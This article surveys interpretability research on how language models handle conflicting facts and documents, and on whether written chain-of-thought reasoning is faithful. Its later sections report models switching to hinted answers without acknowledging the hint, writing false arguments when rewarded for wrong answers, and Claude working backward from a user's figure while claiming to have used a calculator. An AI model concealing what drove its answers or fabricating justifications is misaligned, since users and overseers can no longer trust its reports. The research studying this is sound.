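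### No single place where facts are reconciled

If the same few heads resolved every conflict, an analyst could monitor them for signs of disagreement or change them to correct many answers at once. Pham and colleagues looked for such a universal circuit by identifying heads that were among the top contributors in at least half of the 1,000 conflicts. They found 24 such heads in Qwen, 27 in Llama, 14 in OPT and 5 in GPT-2 XL.

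Patching Qwen's 24 common heads changed the answer for 52% of the invented people, compared with 92% for 30 heads chosen separately for each person. In Llama, the figures were 47% and 81%. The common heads had much less effect on the real subjects, changing the answer for 14% in Qwen and 29% in Llama. In GPT-2 XL, they changed only 5% of answers for the invented people and 3% for the real subjects, but patching five of 1,200 heads was unlikely to have much effect.

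These results show that conflicts share some components, particularly in Qwen and Llama, but the shared components don't explain most answers. The search was also fairly crude because it ranked attention heads by their individual contributions to the output. It could miss a circuit that works through earlier layers or through components other than attention heads. Pham and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence against an easily discoverable universal circuit, but they don't claim that no universal circuit exists.

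They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two facts and that the stronger signal determines the answer. Suppose one circuit adds 4.0 to the score for "Uk" and another adds 3.6 to the score for "Oh". If no other tokens compete, the difference of 0.4 gives "Uk" a probability of 60%. A slightly different question might add another 0.8 to "Oh", reducing the probability of "Uk" to 40%. A program that prints the most probable token would always answer "Uk" to the first question and "Oh" to the second. Each answer would look settled, although nothing in the model had compared the two biographies.

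On this account, an analyst has to trace the circuits for a particular fact to explain an answer about it. A method that works for a question about Cavalli's university may not work for one about his employer or another person's university.

Even one undisputed fact can depend on many parts of a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off individual neurons and moved their outputs between layers. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact was readable even though it was spread out. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Editing that neuron to change one of these facts could therefore affect the other.

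### Claude and the colour of bananas

In January 2026, The Decoder reported an apparently similar division inside Claude. According to its article *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, Anthropic had found that Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. The article describes these mechanisms as unconnected.

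The original experiment, reported in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), compared only how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached two answers. Asked to reply yes or no, the model answered "Yes" to the claim that a banana is yellow and "No" to the claim that a banana is red.

Their method adds what the attribution graph for Michael Batkin left out, the reason an attention head looks at one word instead of another. A head gives each earlier position a score, and higher scores attract more attention. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to divide the activations at both positions into features. Leaving out constant terms and whatever the autoencoders fail to reproduce, the score is

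Σ *a<sub>i</sub>* *b<sub>j</sub>* *w<sub>ij</sub>*

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of feature *i* at the current position, *b<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of feature *j* at the earlier position, and *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the head's response to that pair. The sum covers every pair. Suppose that a "yellow" feature has a strength of 2, a "banana" feature has a strength of 3, and the head's response to the pair is 0.5. The pair then adds 3 to the score. If the response is −0.5, it subtracts 3.

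Kamath and colleagues found two groups of attention heads that respond in opposite ways. "Concordance heads" attend more to "banana" when the claimed colour is yellow than when it is red, and they activate a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes". "Discordance heads" attend more to "banana" when the claimed colour is red, and they activate a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No".

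To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads while the prompt still said "yellow". Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing the strength of a single head's output could also reverse the answer, though turning "No" into "Yes" took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No". They suggest that the model may need several checks to accept a claim but only one clear mismatch to reject it.

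The same heads seemed to check simple sums. They distinguished the correct claim 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23. The model apparently used a feature for numbers separated by five. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it first worked out the sum and compared it with 23, or that it first retrieved "yellow" when checking the claim about colour and compared it with the colour given. They take this as further support for the view that models use distinct mechanisms to compute answers and to check them.

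The published account therefore gives some support to the first part of The Decoder's description, but not to the claim that the mechanisms are unconnected. The experiment compared a true claim with a false one, and did not trace how Claude answers when asked to name a banana's colour. Both groups of heads responded to features for the same fruit and colours. Failing to find a retrieval step is weak evidence that none exists, because the autoencoders miss part of each activation. Anthropic warned that its earlier tracing method could show artifacts of its tools. The interventions make it unlikely that the two groups of heads are such an artifact, but Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary.

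### Asking what a model believes

The banana experiment did not involve contradictory training data, and Claude's two answers were consistent with each other. It shows only how answers to differently worded questions could conflict. Separate routes to an answer can also agree reliably when they draw on the same information.

Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, made a stronger comparison in remarks to *MIT Technology Review* quoted by The Decoder. If page 5 of a book says that pizza is the best food and page 17 says that pasta is, he said, it makes little sense to ask what the book really thinks. The comparison fits Cavalli's two biographies well, because the model learned each one without having to reconcile it with the other. It fits less well with the concordance heads, which apply a similar check to fruit and to sums. Unlike the pages of a book, different parts of a network interact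 by adding their results to the same residual stream, and they jointly determine the next word.

"The model believes that Cavalli attended Ukopnwm" could mean that it completes the sentence with that name, that it says "Yes" when asked whether the claim is true, or that it relies on the claim when answering another question. An analyst has to test each of these separately in a language model, preferably with several wordings, even though people usually expect them to occur together. Pham and colleagues tested only sentence completion. It would be useful to know whether a conflicted model also says "Yes" to both universities when asked about each separately, and whether concordance heads respond to both.

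If the answers agree across all these tests, "believes" is a reasonable summary of the model's behaviour. If they don't, it would be more accurate to report the probability of each answer for each form of the question. That would be less satisfying, but it would help a user predict the model's next answer.

### From a layer to a document

The biography experiment cannot show how to trace a model's false answer to the document that caused it. Pham and colleagues already knew the cause, because they had written the conflicting texts and chosen which model would see them. Patching showed which layers and heads affected the answer. If the University of Ohfgrgr had come from a forum post instead of a biography, the same heads might have carried it, and patching would not have identified the post.

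Cross-model patching also requires a clean model, trained without the documents that caused the conflict. For a commercial chatbot, the developer would have to identify those documents and then train a second version, which would be expensive. Pham and colleagues worked with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and a few thousand short texts.

Conflicts in ordinary training data may look different inside a model. Pham and colleagues caution that their artificial conflicts may not share the statistical properties of natural ones. They trained GPT-2 XL on the invented biographies for 40 passes and Qwen for 20, and the conflicting versions differed at one known point. In ordinary data, one answer may appear in thousands of documents and the other in only a few, some documents may be out of date, and many may copy each other. Pham and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. They focused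 on attention heads and largely left unexamined the other step in each layer, which earlier research had linked to recalling facts.

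## Two passages that disagree with each other

A chatbot that searches the web before answering copies the documents it finds into its prompt. If two of them disagree, an analyst can remove, edit or reorder them, which is rarely possible when the contradiction is in the training data. To explain the answer, the analyst has to determine whether the model detected the disagreement and why it followed one document instead of the other.

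Users often see no sign of a conflict. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested models on texts that gave two contradictory names as the answer to the same question. With texts of about 1,000 words, almost every response gave one name and did not mention the other. The prompt asked for only the name, but models still did not mention most contradictions without that instruction.

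### Six types of conflict

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,781 sets of conflicting passages. The sets cover six types of conflict, three of which have one right answer. In a temporal conflict, each passage was true at a different time. In a misinformation conflict, some passages are false. In an inferential conflict, the contradiction appears only when the reader combines several statements.

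The other three types call for a summary that covers every passage. In ambiguity conflicts, the passages are about different people or things with the same name, such as Peter Cusack the musician and Peter Cusack the rugby league player. In granularity conflicts, they give compatible answers at different levels of detail, such as a broad syndrome and the specific infection causing it. In perspective conflicts, they express opposing views, for example on whether schools should lengthen the school day.

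Yang and colleagues examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the main analyses on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The table gives their results by type. The last column is the first passage's share of the influence on Llama's summaries, in the original order and after shuffling.

| Conflict | When a probe can detect it | Activations compared with consistent inputs | Correct answers, Llama / GPT-OSS | First passage's share, original / shuffled |
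|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Early layers | More concentrated | 19.5% / 63.2% | – |
| Misinformation | Later layers | About the same | 27.5% / 51.8% | – |
| Inferential | Later layers | About the same | 24.8% / 35.7% | – |
| Ambiguity | Early layers | More spread out | – | 69.0% / 59.0% |
| Granularity | Early and late, with a dip between | More spread out | – | 38.4% / 35.3% |
| Perspective | Best in the middle layers | Varies by layer | – | 35.0% / 47.4% |

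### Does the model register the conflict?

Yang and colleagues made a consistent version of every conflicting input by removing passages until the rest agreed. They trained a probe at each layer to tell the two versions apart. For most types of conflict, the AUROC rose above 0.85 in the middle to late layers. The probes detected temporal and ambiguity conflicts earliest, possibly because dates and shared names are visible on the surface of a text.

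The probes did much worse on subtle disagreements. They reliably detected opposing statements about the same claim, but were close to chance on news articles that described the same event with different emphasis. They also did worse on logic puzzles that required several steps than on chains of reasoning with openly incompatible conclusions. However, GPT-5 was instructed to leave about half of the puzzles unchanged when generating them. If the unchanged puzzles stayed in the comparison, some of the "conflicting" inputs contained no added conflict.

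A probe could also score high simply by detecting a prompt's length or number of passages, since removing passages reduces both. The failure on news articles suggests that length is not always enough, because those prompts became shorter too. But the experiment does not separate disagreement from the other differences between the two versions.

A model's activations can also reveal a conflict that the model fails to resolve. Llama's activations revealed temporal conflicts early, yet it answered only 19.5% of those questions correctly, its lowest score on the three conflict types that have a right answer. GPT-OSS-20B's activations also revealed them early, and it answered 63.2% correctly. The conflict signal therefore cannot explain why GPT-OSS-20B did so much better.

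A signal that indicates only that two documents conflict also cannot explain which one a model follows. The documents conflict whichever one comes first, so the signal favours neither.

### How the activations are arranged

Yang and colleagues also tested whether conflicting inputs vary along a few directions or many. They collected the final-token activations for all inputs of one type, subtracted the average, and found the ten directions along which they varied most. The energy ratio is the share of the total variation along those ten directions. If this ratio is 70% for conflicting inputs and 60% for consistent ones, the difference is +10 points, and the variation among conflicting inputs is more concentrated in a few directions.

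The difference was positive for temporal conflicts, negative for granularity and ambiguity, and close to zero for inferential and misinformation conflicts. Yang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models handle each type differently, for example by reducing a temporal conflict to a sequence of events. The texts may also explain part of the pattern. A prompt about two Peter Cusacks covers more subjects than a prompt about one, so its activations might vary in more ways even if the model did nothing special about the ambiguity. The measure describes about a thousand inputs at once, so it cannot explain an individual answer.

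### The effect of order

The third analysis is more useful for explaining a choice. Yang and colleagues ran the model on each passage alone and then on all the passages together. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the activation for passage *i* alone, *μ* the average of these activations, and *c* the activation for the combined prompt. For each passage, they calculated

*b<sub>i</sub>* = cosine of the angle between (*c* − *μ*) and (*a<sub>i</sub>* − *μ*)

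A value of 1 means the combined activation has moved from the average straight towards passage *i*, and −1 means directly away from it. For example, suppose two passages produce the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their average is (0, 0). If the combined prompt produces (0.6, 0.8), *b* is 0.6 for the first passage and −0.6 for the second. In both models, the combined activation leaned towards the earlier evidence at every layer.

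The summaries showed the same preference. Yang and colleagues used Shapley values to divide each summary's likelihood among the passages. Given the average number of passages, equal shares would be roughly 34% for ambiguity, 19% for granularity and 22% for perspective. In Llama, the first passage's shares were 69%, 38% and 35%. Whichever passage came first still contributed the most after shuffling, so its influence does not come only from the dataset's original order. In GPT-OSS-20B, the first passage's shares after shuffling were 55%, 27% and 47%.

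These shares are indirect evidence about the original model, because a separate model with about 1 billion parameters calculated the likelihoods. As a check, Yang and colleagues removed passages from 72 examples. Removing the passage with the highest share reduced the likelihood the original model assigned to its response more than removing the passage with the lowest share did.

Reversing the order of two documents is a more direct test. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six open-weight models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. Average accuracy was 82.5% when the correct page came first and 71.4% when it came second. Reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. Since the pages themselves stayed the same, their order must have caused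 these changes.

The models' confidence did not reliably indicate whether the passages conflicted. When Han and colleagues placed a correct page before a misleading one, four of the six models were more certain on average than with the misleading page alone. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

The first document does not always have an advantage. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models were generally more accurate when the most recent source came later in the prompt. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the effect of order varied considerably between models and types of conflict, and that reasoning models were generally less sensitive to order. An analyst therefore has to measure the effect for the model and task in question.

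Yang and colleagues tried to correct the preference by steering the combined activation towards the average for the separate passages. Llama's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts, from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential conflicts and from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation. GPT-OSS-20B's gains were smaller, at 1 to 10 points.

The paper presents these gains as causal support for its account of the bias. But another direction, which increases reliance on the whole prompt without targeting any position, raised Llama's temporal accuracy to 34.7%. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from using the passages more, and only a small part from correcting the balance between them.

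### Reading which document the model follows

An analyst learns more from a direction that distinguishes the two documents than from a general conflict signal. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) found such a direction in a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model by taking the difference between its average activations when it answered from one document and from the other. At layer 13, this direction identified the chosen document with an AUROC of 0.994. It worked equally well when they swapped the documents, so the result did not simply depend on the documents' positions.

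Steering along the direction changed which document the model followed. In 200 prompts, the unedited model followed the second document of the original pair 51.5% of the time. Adding the direction raised the rate to 74.7%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 32.2%, while a random direction had almost no effect. In a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, steering changed only 28 of 960 answers, compared with 2 for a random direction.

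Assefa and Cho also addressed the problem of prompt length by comparing prompts with the same number of documents. They identified neurons that add to this direction and found that the neurons' combined effect was larger when two documents contradicted each other than when they agreed.

The direction was clear only around the words of the answer and was much weaker at the end of the prompt. It therefore shows which document has more influence as the model writes its answer, but not why. The cause could be the documents' order, their wording or something the model had already learned.

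Choosing a document and telling the user about the conflict also seem to be partly separate. For example, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and another to 1989. The prompt told Qwen to describe any disagreement before answering, but it answered 1989 without mentioning the conflict. Qwen mentioned the conflict in 35.3% of 1,500 responses to prompts of this kind.

The direction that best predicted such disclosure was at layer 17, before the response began. Assefa and Cho tested steering on 109 prompts where the instruction had failed. Their strongest method, which used two directions, made the model acknowledge the conflict in 46 of them. When steered with a single direction, the model gave both Pokémon dates and said the documents alone could not settle the question.

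### The same answers from different rules

Suppose three older articles name Alice as the head of a company and one newer article names Bob. A model might answer "Bob" because that is the most recent claim or because it is the rarest. Choosing the rarest claim works if outdated facts tend to appear more often than their corrections. Both rules give the same answer here, so the answer cannot show which one the model used.

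Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained 75 small language models, each with 26 million parameters, on artificial documents. Each document gave an item the same value between 3 and 16 times, depending on the training set, then gave it a new value once and ended with a question about the current value. Choosing the latest value and choosing the rarest value therefore both gave the correct answer for every training document.

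Many models first learned to ignore the question and copy whatever value appeared at a fixed distance from the end of the document. When the new value was equally likely to appear at any of three distances, this shortcut was right a third of the time, and the models' accuracy stayed near that level, in some cases for thousands of training steps. They then switched abruptly to finding the statements about the item in the question and selecting its current value.

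The switch came much earlier when the training documents repeated the old value more often. With 3 repetitions, it came after an average of 4,220 to 6,100 steps, depending on the random seed that set the run's starting point and the order of its data. With 8 repetitions it came after 740 to 1,180 steps, and with 12 or 16 after about 400. More repetition gave the models more evidence that a frequently stated value was out of date.

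By the end of training, all 75 models were at least 99.9% accurate. To find out which rule each had learned, Liao and Liang edited the test documents. They kept the earliest copy of the old value and changed the other copies to the new value. The new value was still the latest, but the old value was now the rarest. A model that selects only by recency should not change its answer after this edit, whereas one that selects the rarest value should shift towards the old value.

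Three models trained with the same document statistics but different random seeds shifted towards the old value in 9.8%, 47.7% and 97.7% of test documents. The 97.7% result fits the rarity rule, the 47.7% result shows no clear preference, and the 9.8% result suggests that repetition made a value more attractive. In 13 of the 25 training settings, the highest and lowest of the three shares differed by more than 30 percentage points.

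The document statistics still affected how the models behaved on average. Across all runs, the share of documents with a shift towards the old value rose from 48% with 3 repetitions to 96% with 12, then fell to 88% with 16. But an analyst could not infer an individual model's rule from its training data, and testing the model at the wrong time could be misleading. In 32 of the 75 runs, a test shortly before the switch strongly suggested that the model favoured repeated values, although it did not yet have a procedure for resolving the conflict.

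Liao and Liang used tiny models and deliberately made the two rules indistinguishable in training, whereas natural text contains at least some documents that distinguish them. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in how they treat repetition. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), adding distinct documents influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than adding paraphrases did, while paraphrases had more influence in some tests of smaller models.

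In the company example, suppose the next search returns one older article naming Alice and three newer ones naming Bob. A model that follows the latest claim still answers "Bob", but one that follows the rarest claim now answers "Alice". Both models originally answered "Bob", but the explanation "It chose Bob because his article was newer" would have been true only for the first model.

### Influence that does not decide the answer

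A document can also affect a model without determining what the model writes. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three models two sources that named different entities for the same fact. The prompt marked one source as primary. They then swapped the two names, changing nothing else, and measured how this affected the relative probability of the two answers.

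In Llama 3.1 8B, the arrangement of the names shifted the model's preference towards the primary source's answer in 81.1% of cases, but the model preferred that answer in only 34.7%. So in at least 46% of cases, the shift was in the expected direction but too small to make that answer the preferred one. The corresponding minimum was 34% for Mistral-7B and 25% for Qwen2.5-7B.

An analyst can find a large internal effect that does not show in the output, as with refusal signals that are too weak to stop a model from answering.

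Qwen is the clearest case. It preferred the primary source's answer 28.4% of the time with both sources in the prompt and 26.3% of the time with neither claim. From the outputs alone, it seems to have hardly used the sources. To test this, Chen and colleagues weakened the information that attention carried from each source to the position where the model chose its answer. Weakening the primary source lowered the log-odds of its answer by 6.4 compared with a control edit, and weakening the competing source raised them by 5.3. Both sources had strong effects, which partly cancelled out.

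Weakening the primary source changed the chosen word in 23% to 32% of cases across the three models, compared with at most 3% for the control. The word stayed the same in most cases, so an explanation that listed only the sources with a measurable influence would often include one whose removal would not change the answer.

Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse on real cases in which models had contradicted or gone beyond their sources. They amplified the evidence's contribution at the word where the error began. When they quadrupled it, 57.5% of the continuations stated the supported fact, up from 28.8%. With an equally large random change, 25.0% did. In many of these cases, the evidence was available inside the model but too weak to determine the output.

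### When order belongs in the explanation

One of Han and colleagues' health questions is about vaping. According to one web page, vaping may cause a lung disease called "popcorn lung", while according to the other it is harmless. Suppose a model's answer is "harmful" when the warning comes first and "harmless" when it comes second. A faithful explanation would be that the pages supported different answers and their order determined which one the model gave. Explaining the first answer by the warning's greater credibility would be unfaithful, because the warning was the same in both prompts.

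Content can still affect the answer in such a case. Suppose the warning's wording adds 1 to the log-odds of "harmful", and the page in first place adds 2 to whichever answer it supports. With the warning first, the total is +3, or a probability of about 95%. With the warning second, it is −1, or about 27%, because the wording's effect is smaller than the effect of order. An explanation that mentioned only the wording would describe a real influence, but it would wrongly lead the user to expect "harmful" after the pages were swapped.

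Testing whether the order of two documents affects the answer takes only one extra run, with the documents swapped, and does not require access to the model's activations. Five documents can appear in 120 orders, so a developer would probably test a sample. If the answer changes, the system can show both documents and tell the user that the result depended on their order. If the answer stays the same, order did not determine it in the arrangements tested, but an explanation that cites the documents' content could still be wrong, because the model might have favored a claim because it was repeated or relied on what it learned in training.

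## Written reasoning when a hint points to the wrong answer

If a user asked the model why it had called vaping harmful, it would probably cite harm to the lungs, not which web page came first. Many current models give reasons without being asked. Before answering, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, in which it works through the question and sometimes corrects itself.

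This text seems to be the easiest explanation to inspect, because it is in ordinary language and reading it requires neither a probe nor access to the weights. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls it a unique opportunity for safety because people can check it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper also warns that such checks will miss some misbehaviour.

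### An output that becomes an input

A model produces its chain of thought the same way it produces any other text, by predicting one token after another. No step in this process copies the model's activations into words. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares the chain of thought to what a tutor might say to a student. It shows a reasonable way to think through the problem, but the model may have reached its answer differently.

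Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it does not match the two routes in the graph.

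Researchers call written reasoning faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that most tests look for inconsistent behaviour, because the internal process is hard to read. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, then "yes" again when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot reflect how the model reached its answer.

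The text can still affect the answer, because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. A model that has written "6 + 9 = 15" can read the 15 later instead of computing it again. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by inserting mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrasing it. The models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others.

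Chen, Plaat and van Stein took internal features from runs in which a model solved school maths problems step by step and inserted them into runs without written steps. This made the answer more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. Step-by-step prompting can therefore change a model's internal state in ways that affect its answer, but the experiment does not show that the written steps describe that state correctly.

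### The hint experiment

Researchers can test whether written reasoning reports a particular cause of an answer by supplying that cause themselves. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researcher asks the question again in a new conversation and adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, an incorrect option. If the model still answers B, or switches to D, the researcher sets the case aside because there is no sign that the hint worked. If it switches to C, the researcher checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the professor's opinion.

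The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning for 12 of those 30 acknowledges the hint, the score is 40%. The score excludes the other 70 answers, so it does not measure how often the model's writing is unfaithful overall.

Anthropic published results for two reasoning models in April 2025. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and didn't mention the hint.

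Both models are now old. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions (300 on general academic subjects and 198 on graduate-level science), first without a hint and then with each of six hints. Five hints were added text, and with these the models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. The sixth moved the hinted option to first place. It led to only 186 switches, so Young left it out of the main comparison.

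Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify whether each text acknowledged that its answer depended on the hint. It classified 69.7% of the texts as doing so, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained only about 7% of the variation in these rates between models.

DeepSeek R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's, so the higher scores in Young's test don't show that written reasoning has become two or three times as faithful since 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the version of R1 available online may have changed. Comparisons within Young's test are safer. DeepSeek's newer model scored 15 percentage points higher than R1 in that test, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 points higher than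 the older QwQ-32B, but two pairs of models are not much evidence of a trend.

The score also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young classified the same texts a second time by searching for keywords such as "professor said" and passing the remaining texts to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
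|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

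The professor hint has the second-lowest score according to Claude Sonnet 4 and the highest according to the keywords and panel. This is probably because the keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. A model can write that a professor favours C, then argue for C on other grounds without acknowledging that the opinion made a difference. The choice of method also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4 and first according to the keywords and panel.

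Some answers may switch to the hinted option by chance. Suppose that 15% of a model's answers would change after any small alteration to the prompt, and that a third of those would land on the hinted option. Then 5% of all hinted runs would wrongly appear to show the hint's influence. In Young's study, an average of 20.2% of the least susceptible model's answers switched after a hint, so about a quarter of those switches could be due to chance. Leaving the hint out of the written reasoning would be accurate in those cases, but it would still lower the model's score.

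A version of the test in *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model first answered correctly and suggesting a wrong answer to each. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the suggested answer by guessing.

Users who see only the final answer may learn much less than those who can read the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress their acknowledgement of the hint. The prompt may explain the gap more simply, because it told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask for reasons.

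### A calculation that runs backwards

The hint experiment can show that the reasoning left something out, but not how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues examined one such case with an attribution graph, the method they had used for the question about Michael Batkin. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model has no calculator and cannot easily work out this cosine. They also wrote in the prompt that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

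The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4, which agreed with the user. In the graph, the model worked backward from the user's 4 to the 0.8. Features for the user's 4 combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5 to produce 4 / 5 = 0.8, the number that would make the result 4. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the user's 4, the model no longer wrote 0.8.

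Checking the arithmetic might not have exposed this. If 23,423 is in radians, its cosine is about 0.76, so a reader with a calculator could take 0.8 for a rounded value, even though the model had not derived it from the cosine.

Lindsey and colleagues compared this with a problem that used the square root of 0.64 instead of the cosine. That root is also 0.8, so the written steps looked much the same. This time the graph led from the 0.64 in the question, through features for the square root of 64, to 0.8, which showed that the model had done the calculation it described. When the researchers asked about the cosine without suggesting an answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, but the graph contained no sign of a calculation.

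These are a few examples from one model, and a calculation missing from the graph could be hidden in the part the graph fails to reproduce. The evidence for the backward route is stronger, because suppressing its starting point changed the number the model wrote.

An attribution graph also explains only one token at a time. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to follow a whole text. The method decodes the model's internal state into words at every token the model writes, then uses a classifier trained on the results to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

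### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the hint?

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that written reasoning is not a sufficient explanation unless researchers verify it, for example with activation patching. Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that the usual evidence against written reasoning is weaker than it seems. Exame reports that their paper appeared at ACL, a language technology conference, in July 2026.

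Zaman and Srivastava mainly object that the hint test classifies some incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many components, and a short text has to leave most of it out. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to look at C again, find an argument for it, and choose C because of that argument. If the text contains the argument but doesn't mention the professor, it counts as unfaithful under the hint test. They would call it incomplete, because the argument did help produce the answer.

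Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result with three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Their hints were a professor's opinion, an answer listed in the question's metadata, and black squares that marked the suggested option. In every combination of model, hint and question set, the test labelled at least 80% of the texts unfaithful. They then applied other measures to the texts that had failed.

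They replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, left the hint in place and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to the original answer, so they counted the text as faithful. More than 20% of the texts passed this test in many settings, and 60% passed for Llama 3.2 3B with the black squares.

They adjusted the model's weights to make it forget one written step, then asked for an answer without any written reasoning. If the answer changed, they counted the step as something the model relied on. A text passed if the model relied on at least one of its steps, which is a lenient standard. They could test only texts where the model gave the same answer with and without the written reasoning. In Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of these texts passed, whatever the hint or question set. Gemma did better on the first measure and worse on this one, so the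 alternatives to the hint test also disagree with each other.

**Sampling more texts.** A model can write many different texts for the same question. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 per question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. If *n* texts remain and *c* of them mention the hint, the probability that at least one of *k* randomly chosen texts mentions it is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

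where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With the professor hint, this probability came close to 90% for Gemma at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two models. With the other two hints, it hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the professor often influences the reasoning without appearing in a given text, and that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

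This is the weakest part of Zaman and Srivastava's case. The measure can only rise or stay level as *k* grows, whatever the reason for the omissions. If 10 of 100 texts mention the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 84%, even though 90 texts omit it. If only one of the 100 mentions it, faithful@16 is 16%. They argue that chance would have produced similar growth for all three hints, but if the models mention some hints more often than others, that alone would be enough to produce one steep curve and two nearly flat ones. A user normally reads one text, so faithful@1 is the more relevant figure.

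**Separating two routes.** The strongest evidence for their objection comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the text. Let *x* be the original question and *t* the reasoning written for it. Let *x*<sub>h</sub> be the question with the hint and *t*<sub>h</sub> the reasoning written after the hint, which does not mention it. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

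direct effect = *p*(*x*<sub>h</sub>, *t*) − *p*(*x*, *t*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *t*<sub>h</sub>) − *p*(*x*, *t*)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 5% with the original question and the reasoning written without the hint. Adding the hint to the question while keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 35%, so the direct effect is 30 percentage points. Removing the hint and substituting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it gives 45%, so the indirect effect is 40 points. Here, much of the hint's effect comes through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions the hint.

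With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was usually larger when the metadata listed the answer, as one would expect if the model takes the answer from the metadata and justifies it afterwards. The indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares. Results were less consistent across larger models, and in Qwen3 32B, the text written after the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

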